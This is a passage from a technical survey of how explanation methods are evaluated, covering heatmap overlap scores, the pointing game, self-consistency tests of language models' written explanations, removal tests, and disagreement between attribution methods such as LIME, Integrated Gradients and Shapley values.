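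Highlighting everything guarantees perfect recall, and highlighting a single cell gives perfect precision if that cell is in the stored region, so neither measure means much alone. Intersection over union penalises both strategies, but not always enough. Highlighting the whole photograph scores 0.31, more than an explanation that picks five cells and gets two right. If the stored region had 12 cells, highlighting everything would score 0.75. Evaluators should therefore also report the scores for highlighting everything and for highlighting random regions of the same size as the explanation.

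The ratios also don't depend on which correct cells an explanation found. The three highest-scoring cells hold 78% of the region's total score and the three lowest hold 37%, but highlighting either set gives a recall of 0.60. Since the dataset stores the scores, an evaluator can also calculate recall weighted by score, though this measure relies more on the reference method's exact numbers.

When the dataset stores duplicated evidence as alternatives, such as two views of the same dog, the evaluator can compare the explanation with each alternative and keep the best score. An explanation that highlights only one view would get a recall of about one half if it were scored against both views together.

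A heatmap gives every pixel a score, so the evaluator needs a cut-off before counting highlighted pixels. The choice can greatly affect the result. On MedGround-Bench, tuning the cut-off doubled the average overlap for Integrated Gradients. The evaluator can set the cut-off fairly by choosing it for each explanation method on separate inputs, or by taking as many of the heatmap's top-scoring pixels as the stored region contains, which makes precision and recall equal.

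### The highest point and the share of the score

The *pointing game* avoids the cut-off by looking only at a heatmap's highest point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced it for photographs in which people had marked the objects. A heatmap scores a hit if its maximum lies on an object of the named class, with a tolerance of 15 pixels, and a miss otherwise:

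accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

A heatmap can score a hit without covering the whole object, which suits cases where a model recognises a dog by its face alone.

A random cell would hit the five-cell region 31% of the time. On real photographs, always pointing at the centre can do much better. Zhang and colleagues found that it scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC and 27.7% on COCO, whose objects are often smaller. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on PASCAL VOC with one network, slightly worse than pointing at the centre.

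Their own best method scored 80.0% on PASCAL VOC and 49.6% on COCO with the same type of network. These results look far apart, but both are about a third of the way from the centre guess to a perfect score:

(80.0 − 69.5) / (100 − 69.5) = 0.34

(49.6 − 27.7) / (100 − 27.7) = 0.30

Ties can also inflate the score. Suppose an explanation divides the 16 cells into four 2-by-2 blocks and gives every cell in a block the same score. Three blocks contain at least one cell of the stored region. If the evaluator counts a hit whenever any of the tied cells is correct, choosing a block at random succeeds 75% of the time. If the evaluator instead draws one cell at random from the top-scoring block, the rate falls back to 31%. According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), such ties inflate the scores of LIME and KernelSHAP on image segments, and most of their advantage disappears when the evaluator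 draws a single pixel from those tied for the maximum.

An explanation that only marks pixels as in or out has no highest point. To score such explanations with the pointing game, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) produced masks of four sizes, added them together and blurred the sum. The result depends partly on the sizes and the blur, so the dataset's instructions should specify both.

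Another measure uses the whole heatmap without a cut-off. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls it relevance mass accuracy:

share inside = positive score inside R / positive score in the whole image

A flat heatmap scores 0.31 in the example, the same as the region's share of the area. A heatmap that puts 90% of its score on one correct cell and the rest outside the region gets 0.9, even though that cell covers only a fifth of the region. The paper uses this measure rather than intersection over union because a classifier may use just part of an object, and a faithful heatmap shouldn't lose points for leaving out the rest. Its second measure, relevance rank accuracy, takes the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the region contains, and counts how many are inside it.

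The CLEVR-XAI images show three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere made of?", the correct region is that sphere. Another question about the same image can have a different correct region, so a heatmap that always marks the most conspicuous object will fail on some questions. Complex questions involve several objects, and the paper provides several regions for each, ranging from the few objects the question singles out to every object in the scene. Scoring a heatmap against each of these regions shows how much the result depends on the region's size.

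For colour images, many explanation methods give each pixel separate scores for red, green and blue, which then have to be combined. The paper tries ten ways of combining them and reports the best one for each explanation method and measure. This is fair to every method, but it makes the reported scores somewhat optimistic, because a user without the selected regions to score against couldn't tell which combination is best.

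The measures can rank explanation methods in opposite orders. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods on ResNet-18, an older image network. On X-ray scans of luggage, Grad-CAM had the highest pointing accuracy (69.8%) and the lowest intersection over union (0.124). On photographs of men and women, Integrated Gradients had the lowest pointing accuracy (21.4%) and the highest intersection over union (0.344). An evaluator who chose the measure after seeing these results could make either method look best or worst. Human annotators marked the correct regions, so the results don't show which method was more faithful to the network.

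The choice of metric should depend on how people will use the explanation. If a radiologist will look first at the brightest spot, the pointing game is a good fit because it checks whether that spot falls inside a selected region. If an auditor needs all the evidence behind a decision, recall matters more, but precision should also be reported to identify explanations that mark too much.

### Whether the text names the region

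A list of important words is easy to score. If the stored words are "tedious" and "overlong" and a language model lists "tedious" and "film", precision and recall are both 0.5. A free-form explanation is harder to score because the evaluator has to test separately whether it refers to the region, whether the model used the region when writing it, and whether it correctly implies what would happen without the region.

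The simplest test checks whether the explanation mentions the selected region. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes a version in which a helper model inserts words into the input. The explanation fails if the insertion changes the target model's prediction but the explanation doesn't mention the inserted words. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the insertion may have shifted the model's attention to other words, which then caused the change.

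This version tests only insertions that changed the prediction, so an explanation that repeats the entire input always passes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* therefore also includes insertions that did not change the prediction. For each insertion, it records influence (1 if the prediction changed, otherwise 0) and mention (1 if the explanation mentioned the insertion, otherwise 0). The score, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between the two over all insertions.

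Suppose 50 regions influenced the prediction and 50 control regions didn't. If the explanations mention 40 of the influential regions and 10 of the controls, the correlation is

(40 · 40 − 10 · 10) / (50 · 50) = 0.6

Mentioning everything gives zero, as does mentioning nothing. A dataset with control regions can use this score directly.

Recognising a mention is the weak point. The paper searches for the inserted word and its grammatical variants, and acknowledges that this misses synonyms. If the stored word is "tedious", the search would miss a text that complains that the film drags. It would also count a mention in a text that denies that "tedious" played any part. A language model can be used to judge the meaning instead, but it also makes mistakes. When Li and colleagues used one to compare descriptions of a model's internal features, its judgments matched people's about 81% of the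 time.

### Whether the text draws on the same input

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, *CC-SHAP*, doesn't look for words in the explanation. It compares the parts of the input that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation:

1. Estimate a Shapley value φⱼ for each input token j, using the probability of the answer as the output.
2. Divide each value by the sum of their absolute sizes, so that answers with large and small probabilities are comparable: rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|.
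3. Do the same for every token of the written explanation and average the results, which gives each input token one contribution to the whole explanation.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions.

For lists p and e, the last step is

CC-SHAP = Σⱼ pⱼeⱼ / (√Σⱼ pⱼ² · √Σⱼ eⱼ²)

The result is 1 if the two lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. The comparison covers only the tokens of the original input, not the instructions that ask for an explanation.

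Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP and eight existing tests to 11 language models, the newest from 2023, on five tasks with 100 examples each. When models judged whether one sentence followed from another, Llama 2 7B had an average CC-SHAP score of −0.11 and its chat version 0.13. Mistral 7B averaged −0.08 and its chat version 0.18. Even the chat versions' scores are low, but sampling may be part of the reason. For an input of 50 tokens, the procedure tries only 101 of the 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, and random errors in the Shapley values would push the similarity towards zero.

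For Llama 2 7B on this task, the share of explanations classed as faithful ranged from 1% to 65% across the existing tests. CC-SHAP needs no altered inputs and no judgement about what the text means, but it took about four minutes per example.

A builder who already has influential regions can use a variant that takes less computation. The dataset already contains the answer's scores, so the evaluator only has to compute the explanation's scores and measure how much of their total falls inside the stored region, using the same ratio as for heatmaps.

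### The Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank

Admoni and colleagues applied the idea on a much larger scale in their *Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank*, the collection of over 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations mentioned earlier. The two target models, Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.2 3B, each answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets. Each model then received the question with its own answer and wrote five different short explanations of its choice. The datasets have about 21,400 questions, so the decision total appears to count most of them four times, once for each combination of model and attribution method.

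The attribution methods were LIME and Layer Integrated Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that assigns scores at a chosen layer of the network. Both explain the log-probability of a whole text, so the same procedure works for the answer and for each explanation.

To compare the scores, Admoni and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity and the Spearman rank correlation:

Spearman = 1 − 6 Σⱼ dⱼ² / [m(m² − 1)]

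Here m is the number of input tokens and dⱼ is the difference between token j's rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. A small example shows how differently the two measures can behave:

| Word | Answer | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tedious | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| overlong | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| sometimes | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| film | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
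| Cosine similarity with the answer | | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Spearman correlation with the answer | | 0.20 | 1 |

Explanation 1 depends on "tedious" exactly as much as the answer did, and the other words barely affect the cosine similarity. Explanation 2 depends on all the words almost equally, but their order of influence is right, and the Spearman correlation measures only that order.

Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman because it separates a question's five explanations more clearly. These are the results for the larger model on ECQA, a collection of common-sense questions:

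| Scores and measure | Lowest of five | Mean | Highest of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, cosine | 0.077 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| LIME, Spearman | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.318 |
| Layer Integrated Gradients, cosine | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Layer Integrated Gradients, Spearman | 0.338 | 0.417 | 0.491 |

This also casts doubt on a strength that Parcalabescu and Frank claim for CC-SHAP, which uses cosine similarity. They found that CC-SHAP scores varied little between runs, even when the model wrote a different explanation each time. But this could be because cosine similarity is insensitive to differences between explanations.

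Noise also spreads scores out, so a wide spread doesn't prove that a measure is better. Most tokens in a question have little influence, so their ranks can change when LIME draws new random masks. Spearman correlation gives an error among these ranks as much weight as an equally large error at the top. Scoring the same explanation several times with new masks would show how much of the gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring explanations is noise. For a dataset of influential regions, comparing only the top-ranked tokens may be more useful than either measure.

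Consistency was almost the same for correct and incorrect answers, with average Spearman correlations differing by at most 0.011. This is reassuring because an explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong.

#### Training on the scores

Admoni and colleagues then used the bank to train the models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes preferred text more probable relative to rejected text. For each question, they used the explanation with the highest Spearman correlation as the preferred text and the one with the lowest as the rejected text. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation on ECQA with LIME scores.

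| Who decides and who explains | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model does both | 0.182 | 0.225 |
| Original decides, trained model explains | 0.202 | 0.227 |
| Trained model does both | 0.206 | 0.247 |

For the larger model, most of the improvement remains when the original model makes the decisions, so the explanations themselves changed. Almost all of the smaller model's improvement disappears in the same test. Training seems to have changed what that model's decisions depend on, which doesn't help explain the original model.

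Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred explanations made consistency worse, lowering the larger model's correlation from 0.182 to 0.107 when the trained model was used for both tasks. Admoni and colleagues conclude that a model also needs to be trained on the rejected explanations. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5%, and three graduate students rated the explanations about as plausible after DPO as before (2.88 compared with 2.92 out of 3).

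Models trained on ECQA or on easy science questions also improved on two question collections they had not been trained on, by 9.5% to 14.3% when the trained model both made the decisions and explained them. The results are much less convincing for Qwen2.5-7B, which is from another model family. The lowest correlation among the five explanations rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087, and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232.

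The gains did not carry over from one attribution method to the other. After training with Layer Integrated Gradients on ECQA, the correlation measured with LIME stayed at 0.177 for one model and went from 0.194 to 0.192 for the other. Training with LIME did not reliably improve the results with Layer Integrated Gradients either.

LIME and Layer Integrated Gradients gave the same explanation the highest consistency score in about 20% of 10,880 ECQA examples, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Chance would produce the same figures, although Admoni and colleagues describe them as moderate agreement. Two random rankings of five explanations have the same winner 20% of the time, and their top threes overlap by 60% on average. The most consistent explanation according to LIME is therefore close to a random choice according to Layer Integrated Gradients.

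Admoni and colleagues trained only on Spearman correlation, but cosine similarity improved too. They argue that the training therefore did not merely exploit quirks of one method. This evidence is weak because both measures use the same attribution scores, so an artefact of LIME could raise both. It is safer to conclude that each method defines influence differently, and that training improved consistency under one definition.

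### Why consistency is not yet faithfulness

Even if every attribution method agreed, a high score would show only that the answer and the explanation depended on the same input tokens. The measure does not assess what the explanation claims. For example, the explanations "the word 'tedious' decided it" and "the word 'tedious' made no difference" may both depend strongly on "tedious", but at most one of them is true.

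Parcalabescu and Frank consider similar contributions necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could use the same words in two unrelated internal processes, one producing the answer and the other a sensible justification. They therefore describe CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency. They say the same of the existing tests, including those that look for mentions, because these tests all compare outputs without examining how the model computed them.

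It isn't clear that similar contributions are necessary. An explanation contains many words, such as "because" and "the", that depend more on grammar than on the evidence, and CC-SHAP averages over all of them. A good explanation of a multiple-choice answer may also discuss why the other options are wrong, which draws on parts of the question that hardly affected the choice. In later work on vision-language models, Parcalabescu and Frank found that the image mattered more for writing the explanation than for giving the answer. This difference lowers consistency, but describing evidence might require more information from the image than using it does. A low score is therefore a reason to examine an explanation but doesn't prove that it is false.

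### Whether the text predicts what removal does

If a model relied on a region, a good explanation should let someone predict the model's output without that region. The most direct test is to remove the region and check the prediction.

Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind using hints in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. They worded the hints to change Qwen3-8B's answer in about half of the cases. The explaining model had to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint and what the new answer would be.

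| Explaining model | Both parts correct | Whether the answer changes (F1) | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 | 35.3% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is averaged here over changed and unchanged answers. The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. When the answer did change, the model named the new answer in 10.3% of cases.

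Li and colleagues attribute the trained Qwen model's lead over Llama to privileged access, meaning that a model can draw on its own internal workings to explain itself. The lead may instead come from the explaining model answering the question while ignoring the hint, since a copy of Qwen3-8B will usually give the same answer as the original. Predictions made this way would still be useful, but they wouldn't show that the model had examined its own computation.

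Li and colleagues get their labels from direct removal instead of ranked scores. The builder of a dataset of influential regions can do the same, having already recorded what deleting each region does. The reference method then affects which regions are tested but not which answers count as correct. If only 10% of deletions change the output, always predicting "no change" is right 90% of the time, so the evaluator should balance the cases or report a correlation.

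The newest models also underestimate how much their answers depend on the input. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They withheld the text or the image, or, in one task, half of the camera views. They asked each model for an answer and a prediction of what it would answer with the missing input restored, then restored the input and ran the model again.

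In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, restoring the input changed the answer more often than the model had predicted. In the other two, the answer never changed. When models assigned genres to films from a poster and a plot summary, restoring whichever was missing changed the answer in 70.1% of cases for the median combination. The median rate of predicted changes was at most 9.6% on every task. The genre figure is high partly because adding or dropping a single genre counts as a change.

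The wording of the prompt explains some of this gap. The standard prompt included a remark that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. For two of the models, removing this remark raised the median rate of predicted changes on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%. But across four alternative wordings, actual changes exceeded predicted ones in 52 of 64 combinations. The prompt for the final run also didn't ask for a self-report, and this difference alone may have changed a few answers.

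Javadov and colleagues also tested claims about sufficiency by giving models both inputs and asking what they would have answered from each one alone. The models' replies implied that neither input was enough for 14.3% of films, but the figure was 38% when the models were actually run on each input separately. An evaluator could similarly ask a model what it would have answered from a stored region alone and compare the reply with the result of that region's insertion test.

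#### Training a model to predict and to disclose

A model that correctly predicts an influence won't necessarily mention it when explaining itself. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, from July 2026, separates the two abilities. In one of its examples, a man called Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model might answer that he wants to be helpful. If the text says that he "secretly" stayed late, the model might instead answer that he wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention the word "secretly".

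The researchers inserted single words like this, or hints such as a teacher's opinion about the answer, and recorded whether the prediction of Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B changed. Half of the cases in the data were influential. They then trained the models in two ways:

- Supervised training taught a model to reply "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the insertion had changed its decision.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded a model's written explanation if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out an uninfluential one.

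For single inserted words, supervised training raised the correlation between predicted and actual influence from −0.013 to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. But when these models explained their decisions, they still failed to mention the words they could identify as influential. Reinforcement learning raised the correlation between influence and mention to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. The paper reports the same figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training on the teacher-style hints. This may be a copying error, so the single-word results are the safer comparison.

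The explanations became shorter, especially when the models mentioned no influence, but they didn't copy more of the prompt. After reinforcement learning, the improvement carried over to other sets of questions, but poorly to other kinds of insertion. Llama trained on single words reached a correlation of only 0.178 on the hints. There was no similar effect when Llama was trained on hints and tested on single words, or with Qwen. A model that learns to disclose one kind of influential region may therefore not disclose others, so the test regions should include kinds that were absent from training.

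The researchers computed the influence labels before training and didn't update them. Training can change a model's decisions, so a word that once changed the answer may no longer do so. The researchers warn that part of the improvement may come from decisions shifting towards the old labels. Any dataset of influence labels has this problem, so after training changes the target model, someone has to remove the regions again and record what the new model does.

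## Finding out whether the result depends on the reference method

If an attribution method produces the regions treated as correct, a high score may show only that the tested explanation resembles that method. In the extreme case, the reference method tested against its own regions would get a perfect score even if its attribution scores were random numbers.

In the model with four regions, the choice of reference method can decide which explanation wins. Suppose one explanation identifies region A, the clearer view of the dog, and another identifies region C, the separate evidence for "dog". If the dataset stores only the most influential region, the first explanation wins under Shapley values, which select A, and the second wins under leave-one-out, which selects C. If the dataset stored two regions, both methods would select A and C, and the explanations would tie. But a reference method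 that scores each region alone would select A and B, so the explanation identifying C would lose.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, call this kind of circular evaluation "agreement as evaluation" and trace it to a 2019 argument that a network's attention weights don't explain its predictions, partly because the weights correlated poorly with gradient × input and leave-one-out scores. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites later research that treated a higher correlation as an improvement. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that such arguments assume one of the methods is nearly ideal.

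Neely and colleagues compared attribution methods on DistilBERT with 500 texts from each of five datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, where 0.5 means two methods put 75% of word pairs in the same order and 0 means 50%. Integrated Gradients correlated at 0.39 to 0.55 with Grad-SHAP, which is based on it, but only at 0.11 to 0.29 with LIME. A dataset built with Integrated Gradients would therefore probably rank Grad-SHAP above LIME, even if LIME were more faithful.

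Neely and colleagues suggest having people check whether explanations match their intuition for the task. That avoids the circularity, but it tests plausibility instead of faithfulness.

### Changing the winner by changing the removal

Checking regions by intervention looks like a way out, because the target model's own output then decides. Ju and colleagues object that a removal test is itself an attribution method. A common version measures

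fall(k) = average of [ p(prediction | text) − p(prediction | text with the top k% of words changed) ]

If the test deletes a single word, it computes exactly the leave-one-out score. In their view, the test measures how similar the tested method is to the removal procedure.

Their 2021 experiment used a BERT model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 86.4% accuracy. They compared leave-one-out, with the word deleted, to two other attribution methods:

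- Marg averages over the words that could have stood in that place, weighted by how likely BERT considers each one.
- HEDGE replaces everything except a word or phrase with padding and measures how firmly the model still classifies the text.

They then tested all three methods with different kinds of removal. In the first four rows of the table, they changed the words each method ranked highest, and in the last two, they padded the words it ranked lowest.

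| Test | Better if | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete top words, fall in probability | Higher | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Delete top words, area under the curve | Lower | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replace top words, fall in probability | Higher | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replace top words, area under the curve | Lower | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 |
| Pad lowest words, first measure | Higher | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |
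| Pad lowest words, area under the curve | Higher | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 |

Each method scores best on the tests that most resemble its own procedure. Leave-one-out scores best on both deletion tests, Marg on both replacement tests and HEDGE on both padding tests. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare attribution methods, since anyone can pick a test that favours their own method.

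The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the choice of replacement decided whether leave-one-out or Marg won, and Marg's lead of 0.013 in one test is small. HEDGE came last in all four tests that changed the top words, whether they deleted or replaced them. It won only when the test kept the top words and padded the others. That test measures sufficiency rather than necessity, so HEDGE's results don't contradict each other.

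If deleting certain words lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.54 on average, that is a fact about the target model, whichever method chose the words. This is a good reply to the claim that a removal test is just another attribution method. It is a mistake, though, to call that number the words' importance without mentioning deletion. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that a score should depend on the baseline, and that this is a fault only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. An intervention is therefore a better basis for an answer key than attribution scores alone, provided the key's description names the intervention.

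Research on images suggests that the choice of replacement may matter less than the choice of test. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 attribution methods on eight datasets. On ImageNet, deletion scores using the average colour had a rank correlation of 0.87 with those using a blurred version and 0.85 with those using random values. For insertion, the correlation between average colour and random values was only 0.54. Different tests mostly had low correlations with one another. These figures are averages over the attribution methods, so they seem to show whether the same images score well under both replacements. Two methods could still swap ranks, as leave-one-out and Marg did.

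Removal tests can also disagree with a key that the experimenter designed. In one synthetic task in *AttributionLab* (2023), Integrated Gradients ranked first of eight methods on both insertion and deletion but seventh against the designed key. The paper reports that the key's ranking has a correlation of 0.02 with the insertion ranking and 0.47 with the deletion ranking. The ranks it lists give −0.36 and −0.19, so the agreement was worse than reported.

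### How often methods disagree

How much the choice of reference matters depends on how often the candidates disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by interviewing 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable, so they looked at which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures:

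| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both methods select |
| Rank agreement | Share that both select and put in the same position |
| Sign agreement | Share that both select with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both select with the same position and sign |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the order of a chosen set of features |
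| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order |

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" applies LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on tables, news texts and photographs. One table, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants with seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in negatively correlated orders for some defendants. Gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, and the plain gradient with SmoothGrad, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

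Feature agreement looked better, but Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features, which makes high scores easy to get. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the score can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71.

Disagreement was worse on news texts, where the features are words. Most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored segments, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when they scored pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units may explain the difference. The similarity between LIME and KernelSHAP could equally explain it, since both fit a simple formula to the model's outputs on masked inputs.

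In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7.0%. Common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Fourteen participants had met disagreements in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, 36% described no way of resolving the disagreements, and only two people (14%) suggested measuring faithfulness. If dataset builders choose a reference method in the same way, their reference labels may therefore depend on the method's reputation.

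### Different answers to different questions

Disagreement doesn't have to mean that a method is wrong, since methods often compute different quantities, as Sarpong and Commey caution.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves that when two methods explain the same output and remove features in the same way, any difference between their scores comes from how they divide up interactions. Interactions are the effects that features have only in combination. The theorem covers scoring each feature alone, Shapley values and leave-one-out.

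The four-region example fits this exactly. A alone raises the output by 6 and B alone by 5.4, but together they raise it by only 6, so the overlap is 5.4. The methods differ only in which region's score they subtract the overlap from. The table also includes Integrated Gradients, which the theorem's three types don't cover.

| Reference method | Subtracted from A | Subtracted from B | Score of A | Score of B |
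|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each region alone | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Shapley values | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0 | 5.4 | 6 | 0 |

Herbinger and colleagues reduce disagreement by splitting the data into groups with few feature interactions. In their example, a model contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The score for x₁ is zero when it is scored alone, because its effect cancels out over the two values of x₂, and 3x₁x₂ when the other features are present. Both scores are 3x₁ among inputs where x₂ = 1. This works well for tables with a few meaningful columns, but ordinary photographs have no such columns to split on.

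Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, attribute the disagreement between methods mainly to baselines. Suppose a model adds up its features, and one of them is 2 in this input and averages 2 in the data. Its contribution is 2 when measured from a baseline of zero but 0 when measured from the average, so it can rank first with one baseline and last with the other.

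They trained networks on synthetic tables in which they knew each feature's effect, then correlated each feature's scores with its true effects over 1,000 inputs. After they centred the features on zero, most methods correlated strongly with the true effects and therefore with each other. The main exceptions were methods based on the plain gradient, which measure how sensitive the output is to a feature rather than how much the feature contributed.

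This result doesn't help much with a dataset of influential regions. The correlation is computed for one feature across many inputs, so adding a constant to all of that feature's scores doesn't change it. But the dataset stores which feature scores highest within each input, and adding a constant can change that. For example, if two features score 2 and 1 on an input, subtracting 2 from every score of the first reverses their order without affecting either feature's correlation. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that rankings within an input can differ for this reason. Their data also contained no interactions or correlated features, so the experiment couldn't reveal disagreements like the one over A and B.

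Attribution methods mostly seem to measure different things, and this affects what an evaluator can claim. An evaluator who uses leave-one-out as the reference can say that one explanation is better than another at finding regions whose removal would lower the output. To call that explanation more faithful without qualification, the evaluator needs evidence that the result holds under other reasonable reference methods.

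### Whether a ranking survives other changes

A ranking may also depend on the target model and the data. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight attribution methods in 26 combinations of four image datasets, six convolutional networks and two orders of removing pixels. They counted a correlation above 0.8 between two rankings as strong.

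| What changed | Comparisons with a strong correlation |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removing the most or the least relevant pixels first | 0 of 9 |

Rankings were much more stable over a network's training, and changed little after the halfway point in the example shown. ROAD, a replacement method designed to make the two removal orders agree, produced no strong correlations in the four settings tested.

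Duan and colleagues then combined all 26 rankings into one. They estimate a score κ for each method such that

κ_p − κ_q = log [ P / (1 − P) ]

where P is the share of settings in which method p beats method q. Gradient × input came first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07. This gap corresponds to winning about 56% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss. A combined ranking is useful to someone who hasn't yet chosen a model, but it can't tell a dataset builder which method is best for one particular target model. Duan and colleagues also hope that using many settings will neutralise the bias from removing pixels. That would work only if the bias pointed in different directions in different settings, and all 26 removed pixels in the same basic way.

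Rankings can vary between the inputs of a single dataset too. Gevaert and colleagues measure this with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

α is 1 if a test ranks the methods identically on every image and 0 if the rankings are random. α was low for most tests. In a worked example on ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues ran a pilot with 64 images and discarded every test with α below 0.3. They also recommend reporting how often one method beats another. DeepSHAP, which averages the results of DeepLIFT over several baselines, beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images in most tests, but lost on most handwritten digits. An evaluator can use the same figures to compare tested explanations.

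### What reduces the dependence

The easiest remedy is to match the methods' settings before comparing them. Besides matching the output, units and baseline, Sarpong and Commey propose checking that both methods define a missing feature in the same way and that neither result changes much with more computation. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) adds score post-processing, such as taking absolute values, to the list of settings to match. Rao and colleagues add the network layer at which each method runs.

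Matching removes accidental differences but can't resolve the conflict over A and C, because all four methods in that example already explain the same output from the same zero baseline.

Another remedy is to take the reference from a different family than the tested explanation. It is safer to compare how the methods replace missing regions and divide overlapping evidence than to rely on family names, since a deletion test, for example, is close to leave-one-out. The evaluator also has to consider all the tested explanations together. A reference based on Integrated Gradients is unrelated to LIME, but it isn't a fair basis for comparing LIME with Grad-SHAP, which is related to Integrated Gradients.

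Using several references is better, provided the evaluator reports the ranking under each one. The Self-Consistency Bank shows why, since its improvements under one attribution method didn't carry over to the other. Agreement among references is still limited evidence. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in radar images, treats strong disagreement as a warning sign but notes that methods that agree closely can all be wrong.

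Averaging the references into a single consensus ranking reduces independent errors, such as the sampling noise in LIME and KernelSHAP, but keeps any error the references share, such as the zero scores for black pixels when every reference uses a black baseline.

The average also depends on how many closely related methods are included. For the four methods in the table, the average score is about 4.0 for A and 3 for C. Suppose the builder instead uses Shapley values and two versions of leave-one-out, such as one that replaces regions with grey and one that blurs them. If both replacements remove the evidence completely, the average is 1.5 for A and 3 for C. The builder would have changed the result by adding a near-duplicate. Selection rules that make methods agree more, such as the peak rule for words, don't make the methods' errors more independent.

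Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model so that attribution methods agree more. They trained networks on tabular data with a penalty whenever the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients disagreed. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that LIME and SmoothGrad put in the same order rose from 56% to 79%, although neither method was part of the penalty. Accuracy fell somewhat. This approach might suit someone still designing a model, but it doesn't suit a dataset about an existing model, because retraining replaces the model to be explained. Schwarzschild and colleagues also say that agreement between methods doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable.

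### A procedure

An evaluator can check for dependence on the reference method as follows:

1. State what the key is supposed to measure, such as the loss when a region is missing, and match the output, units and baseline across all references.
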